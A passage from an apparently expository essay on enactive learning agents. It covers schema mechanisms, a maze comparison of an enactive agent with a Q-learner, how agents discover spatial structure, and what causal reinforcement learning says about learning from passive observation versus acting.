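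In practice, a pair of interactions differs from such a triple mainly by including one more action. The pair "listen, hear left; listen, hear left" adds to the triple "hear left; listen; hear left" the fact that the first sound came from listening. This matters in the tiger problem, where a sound helps to predict the next one if it came from listening but not from opening a door. An agent whose only context is the latest sound averages the two cases. A designer can fix this by adding the last action to the context, so the problem isn't a strong reason to give up separate percepts.

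The two methods differ more in how they handle hidden state. If a schema works only some of the time, Drescher's program can create a synthetic item, a new yes-or-no variable for the unknown condition that makes the schema work. The program then tries to learn when the item is true. In the AABB environment, such an item could come to represent "the last action was a switch".

Georgeon's agent stores longer sequences instead, which works badly when irrelevant events occur between the relevant ones. If the agent can wait any number of times between presses of the button that beeps on every third press, each pattern of presses and waits is a different sequence, and what the agent learned from one doesn't carry over to the others. A variable that counts presses would cover all of these patterns. Georgeon and Sakellariou accept that designers may want to add synthetic elements to the mechanism,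 and ask them to state what these elements assume about the environment.

### A maze with food in it

Hadfi compared an enactive agent with a reinforcement learning agent that used Q-learning, running them one at a time in a maze of 8 by 10 cells. The enactive agent followed the phases above, in a form Hadfi takes from Georgeon, Casado and Matignon's 2015 work on modelling biological agents. Both agents could step forward or turn 90 degrees either way. Every 200 ticks, 20 units of food appeared in the maze, and each trial lasted 1,000 ticks.

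| | Q-learning agent | Enactive agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it receives | the environment states within a certain distance | the interaction it has enacted |
| What it values | food cell +5, empty cell +0.04, obstacle −9 | successful step +10, failed step −1, turn −0.3 |
| What limits its foresight | the distance | the length of its sequences |

With the shortest foresight, the enactive agent scored between 50 and 60 and the Q-learner about 20. The Q-learner improved as its range grew to cover the maze, and it overtook the enactive agent, which got worse as its sequences grew longer because they took more time to carry out, evaluate and learn. The enactive agent became trapped in poor areas of the maze. It did better when it chose at random half the time, which broke up the long sequences. Hadfi expects the difficulty to become intractable with more than the four primitive interactions used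 here.

These scores don't show which model is better, because the two agents were rewarded for different things. The Q-learner received states and was rewarded for food, while the enactive agent got nothing for food and a great deal for walking. If the enactive agent paces up and down a corridor of five cells, it takes four steps and two turns each way, for a total valence of 4 × 10 − 2 × 0.3 = 39.4. That is about 6.6 per move, whether or not there is food. Its early lead may only mean that constant walking is a good way to find food when an agent can't see far. Its later failure could equally come from valences that reward pacing.

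A cleaner experiment would have four agents, one for each combination of learning method and set of values. The Q-learner could easily take its last few interactions as its agent state and get +10 for every successful step, and the enactive agent could have an interaction called "step and eat" with a valence of +5. A difference between the Q-learner and the enactive agent that remained under both sets of values would be evidence about the learning methods.

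Hadfi also reports that the enactive agent learned to avoid interactions with negative valence, such as bumping into walls. The evidence is that the variation between 15 runs in the number of negative interactions per 100 ticks shrank over time. But this variation would also shrink if all 15 agents settled on the same high number of bumps, so the average number would have been a better measure.

Georgeon and Sakellariou would reject a contest over food anyway, since their agents have no predefined task. They propose to judge an agent by whether its total valence rises and by how it behaves. For instance, it should distinguish situations that produce the same input, adapt to a new situation without losing what it knew, and touch things in order to decide better. Different runs should also produce individuals with different habits, but this is weak evidence because a poor learner that starts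 at random will develop individual habits too. Total valence is more useful than they suggest, because it allows a direct comparison with any reinforcement learner that has the same inputs and values, and the result wouldn't depend on whether an observer finds the agent interesting.

### Discovering that there is space

Sequences of actions are a clumsy way for an agent to know its surroundings. An agent that has turned left, away from some food, should expect the food to be in front of it after a right turn, even if it has never enacted that sequence near food. It needs some notion of where things are to do this.

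Some researchers have tried to derive that notion from unlabelled signals. In 1997, David Pierce and Benjamin Kuipers worked with a simulated robot that was given no information about what its sensors and motors were. Sensors that sit close together on a body tend to give similar readings, so the robot could work out their layout from the readings alone. It could then learn how each motor signal shifted the readings across that layout.

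David Philipona, Kevin O'Regan and Jean-Pierre Nadal asked in 2003 how an agent could work out the dimensions of the space around it. Their method uses the fact that an agent can compensate for some changes, but not others, by moving. For example, if an object moves to the right, the agent can restore its earlier view by moving right too, but no movement will undo a change in the object's colour.

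Suppose an agent can slide along a rail and change the width of its pupil. In front of it is a lamp that can slide along a parallel rail and change colour. When only the agent changes, its input varies in two independent ways, and the same is true when only the lamp changes. When both change, the input varies in three ways and not four, because the view depends only on where the lamp is relative to the agent. The number of ways in which one can compensate for the other is therefore

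2 + 2 − 3 = 1

which is movement along the rail. For a body that can move and rotate freely in three dimensions, the same calculation would give six, three for position and three for orientation. The agent never needs to know what its signals stand for, but it does have to act, and it also has to keep still while the world changes.

In the architecture behind their predator and fish, Gay and colleagues (2025) build a map out of interactions. For each interaction, the agent learns a "signature", which takes the interactions the agent has just experienced and gives a confidence, from −1 to 1, that an attempt would succeed. The agent adjusts the signature after every attempt and can run it backwards to find which experiences indicate that, say, eating is possible.

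Those experiences also have signatures, so the agent can work back another step to what it would have to experience now for eating to be possible after one move forward. By repeating this, it detects food several moves away and records the food's position as the shortest sequence of interactions that leads there. It updates these records as it moves, even for things it can no longer detect. When its confidence about an interaction is low, the agent tries it out of curiosity to improve its signature.

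Distance in this map is the number of interactions the agent needs to reach something. For an agent that turns 90 degrees at a time, food in the next cell ahead is one interaction away, but food in the next cell behind is three away, since the agent has to turn twice first. This measure is arguably more useful than geometric distance for deciding what to do.

The agent learns the contents of its map, but its designers built in the module that keeps the map. Newer work builds in much more. *Artificial Enactive Inference in Three-Dimensional World* (Georgeon, Lurie and Robertson, 2024) introduces a "spatial" version of the enactive Markov decision process. Its basic elements are control loops that the agent enacts in a three-dimensional Euclidean space containing objects. In *Reducing Intuitive-Physics Prediction Error through Playing* (Georgeon, de Montera and Robertson, 2024), a mobile robot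 has an innate physics engine, like the software that moves objects in a video game, and generates its own behaviour to calibrate the engine. The robot's prediction errors fell over a few tens of interaction cycles, and human observers described its behaviour as playful.

A few tens of cycles is very little experience for a physical robot, and the innate engine probably explains much of that speed. The engine is also a large assumption about the world. Georgeon, de Montera and Robertson contrast their robot with POMDP methods that fix the set of states in advance, and say that it can learn in an open world. They are right that the robot doesn't need a list of everything it may meet. But Georgeon and Sakellariou expected an environment-agnostic agent to learn the structure of its world by itself, and a robot that starts with Euclidean space, objects and a physics engine no longer does that.

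This concession is sensible for robots, because every robot will work in three dimensions. The remaining claim is only that the agent doesn't know in advance which objects it will find or what it can do with them. Designers who use POMDPs can make the same division by writing the geometry into T and leaving the agent to learn the rest.

Even the early agents depended on their designers more than the word "agnostic" suggests. Georgeon and Sakellariou note that the designer chooses the effect and valence of each primitive interaction, and that interesting behaviour arises because these choices suit a particular environment. If turning had a positive valence, their agent would learn to spin on the spot.

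### Can an agent learn by watching?

All these agents learn from their own actions, and Richard Held and Alan Hein's 1963 experiment with kittens suggests that they have to. Two kittens shared a carousel. One moved it by walking, while the other rode along and received the same visual input. Only the kitten that walked developed normal vision. *A Call for Embodied AI*, by Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, cites the experiment as a reason to give artificial intelligence a body.

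Held and Hein tested the kittens on tasks such as stretching out a paw towards an approaching surface and avoiding a visible drop. The passengers' deficit was therefore in using sight to guide movement. This is unsurprising, because the passengers saw how the scene changed but had no matching record of movements that produced the changes. The experiment doesn't show that the passengers had learned nothing about how scenes change.

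A learner might do better if it could watch the actions as well as their results. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) distinguishes questions about seeing, which concern what an observation reveals about the state, from questions about doing, which concern what would happen if the agent acted. Data from passive observation are sometimes enough to answer questions about doing, but not always.

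The tiger problem shows why. Suppose a keeper can see where the tiger is and always opens the other door. A learner gets a log of which doors he opened and what he found, but not of any sounds from behind the doors. The keeper opens each door on about half the days and never meets the tiger, so the learner might conclude that the right-hand door is safe. If it opened that door without knowing where the tiger was, it would meet the tiger half the time, for an expected reward of −45.

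More data wouldn't help. A second world with no tiger, in which the keeper picks a door at random and always finds the reward, would produce the same log, but opening the right-hand door there would instead have an expected reward of +10. No method can tell the two worlds apart from the log. So in a POMDP, passive data don't in general determine the effects of actions, because the hidden state may have influenced both the action and what followed.

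The log still rules out every world in which the right-hand door is usually dangerous. The keeper opened that door and found it safe on half the days, so it must be safe at least half the time.

The difficulty also disappears if the log contains everything the keeper's choice depended on. Suppose he can't see the tiger and decides from sounds that the log records. Among days with the same sounds, his choice of door then carries no further information about the tiger. The learner can therefore learn from the log, without acting, what happens when someone opens either door after those sounds, as long as the keeper sometimes opened each door after hearing them.

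Recent robots provide evidence that most of the learning can come from watching. Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, learned to predict video from more than a million hours of internet footage. Its developers then used less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms to train a version that takes actions into account. Robot arms in two laboratories could use this version to plan how to pick up and put down objects, although none of the robot recordings came from those laboratories.

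This counts against the view that an agent must build its knowledge of the world from its own interactions. The model learned how things generally look and move from video in which it did nothing. The second stage still required records of what the arms did, which the kitten on the carousel lacked. But people had steered those arms, so the model learned the effects of actions it hadn't chosen.

Such recordings can mislead in the same way as the keeper's log. Suppose the people steering a robot arm could see which cups were full, but the camera couldn't, and they moved the full ones slowly. A model trained on the recordings might learn that cups rarely spill, and then move a full one fast. An agent that acts for itself avoids this error because it chooses its actions from its own history, so it has access to everything the choice depended on. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a method in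 which an agent first learns what it can from existing data and then corrects its estimates by experiment. A robot could then reserve its own actions for questions that recordings can't settle, such as how fast it can carry a full cup.
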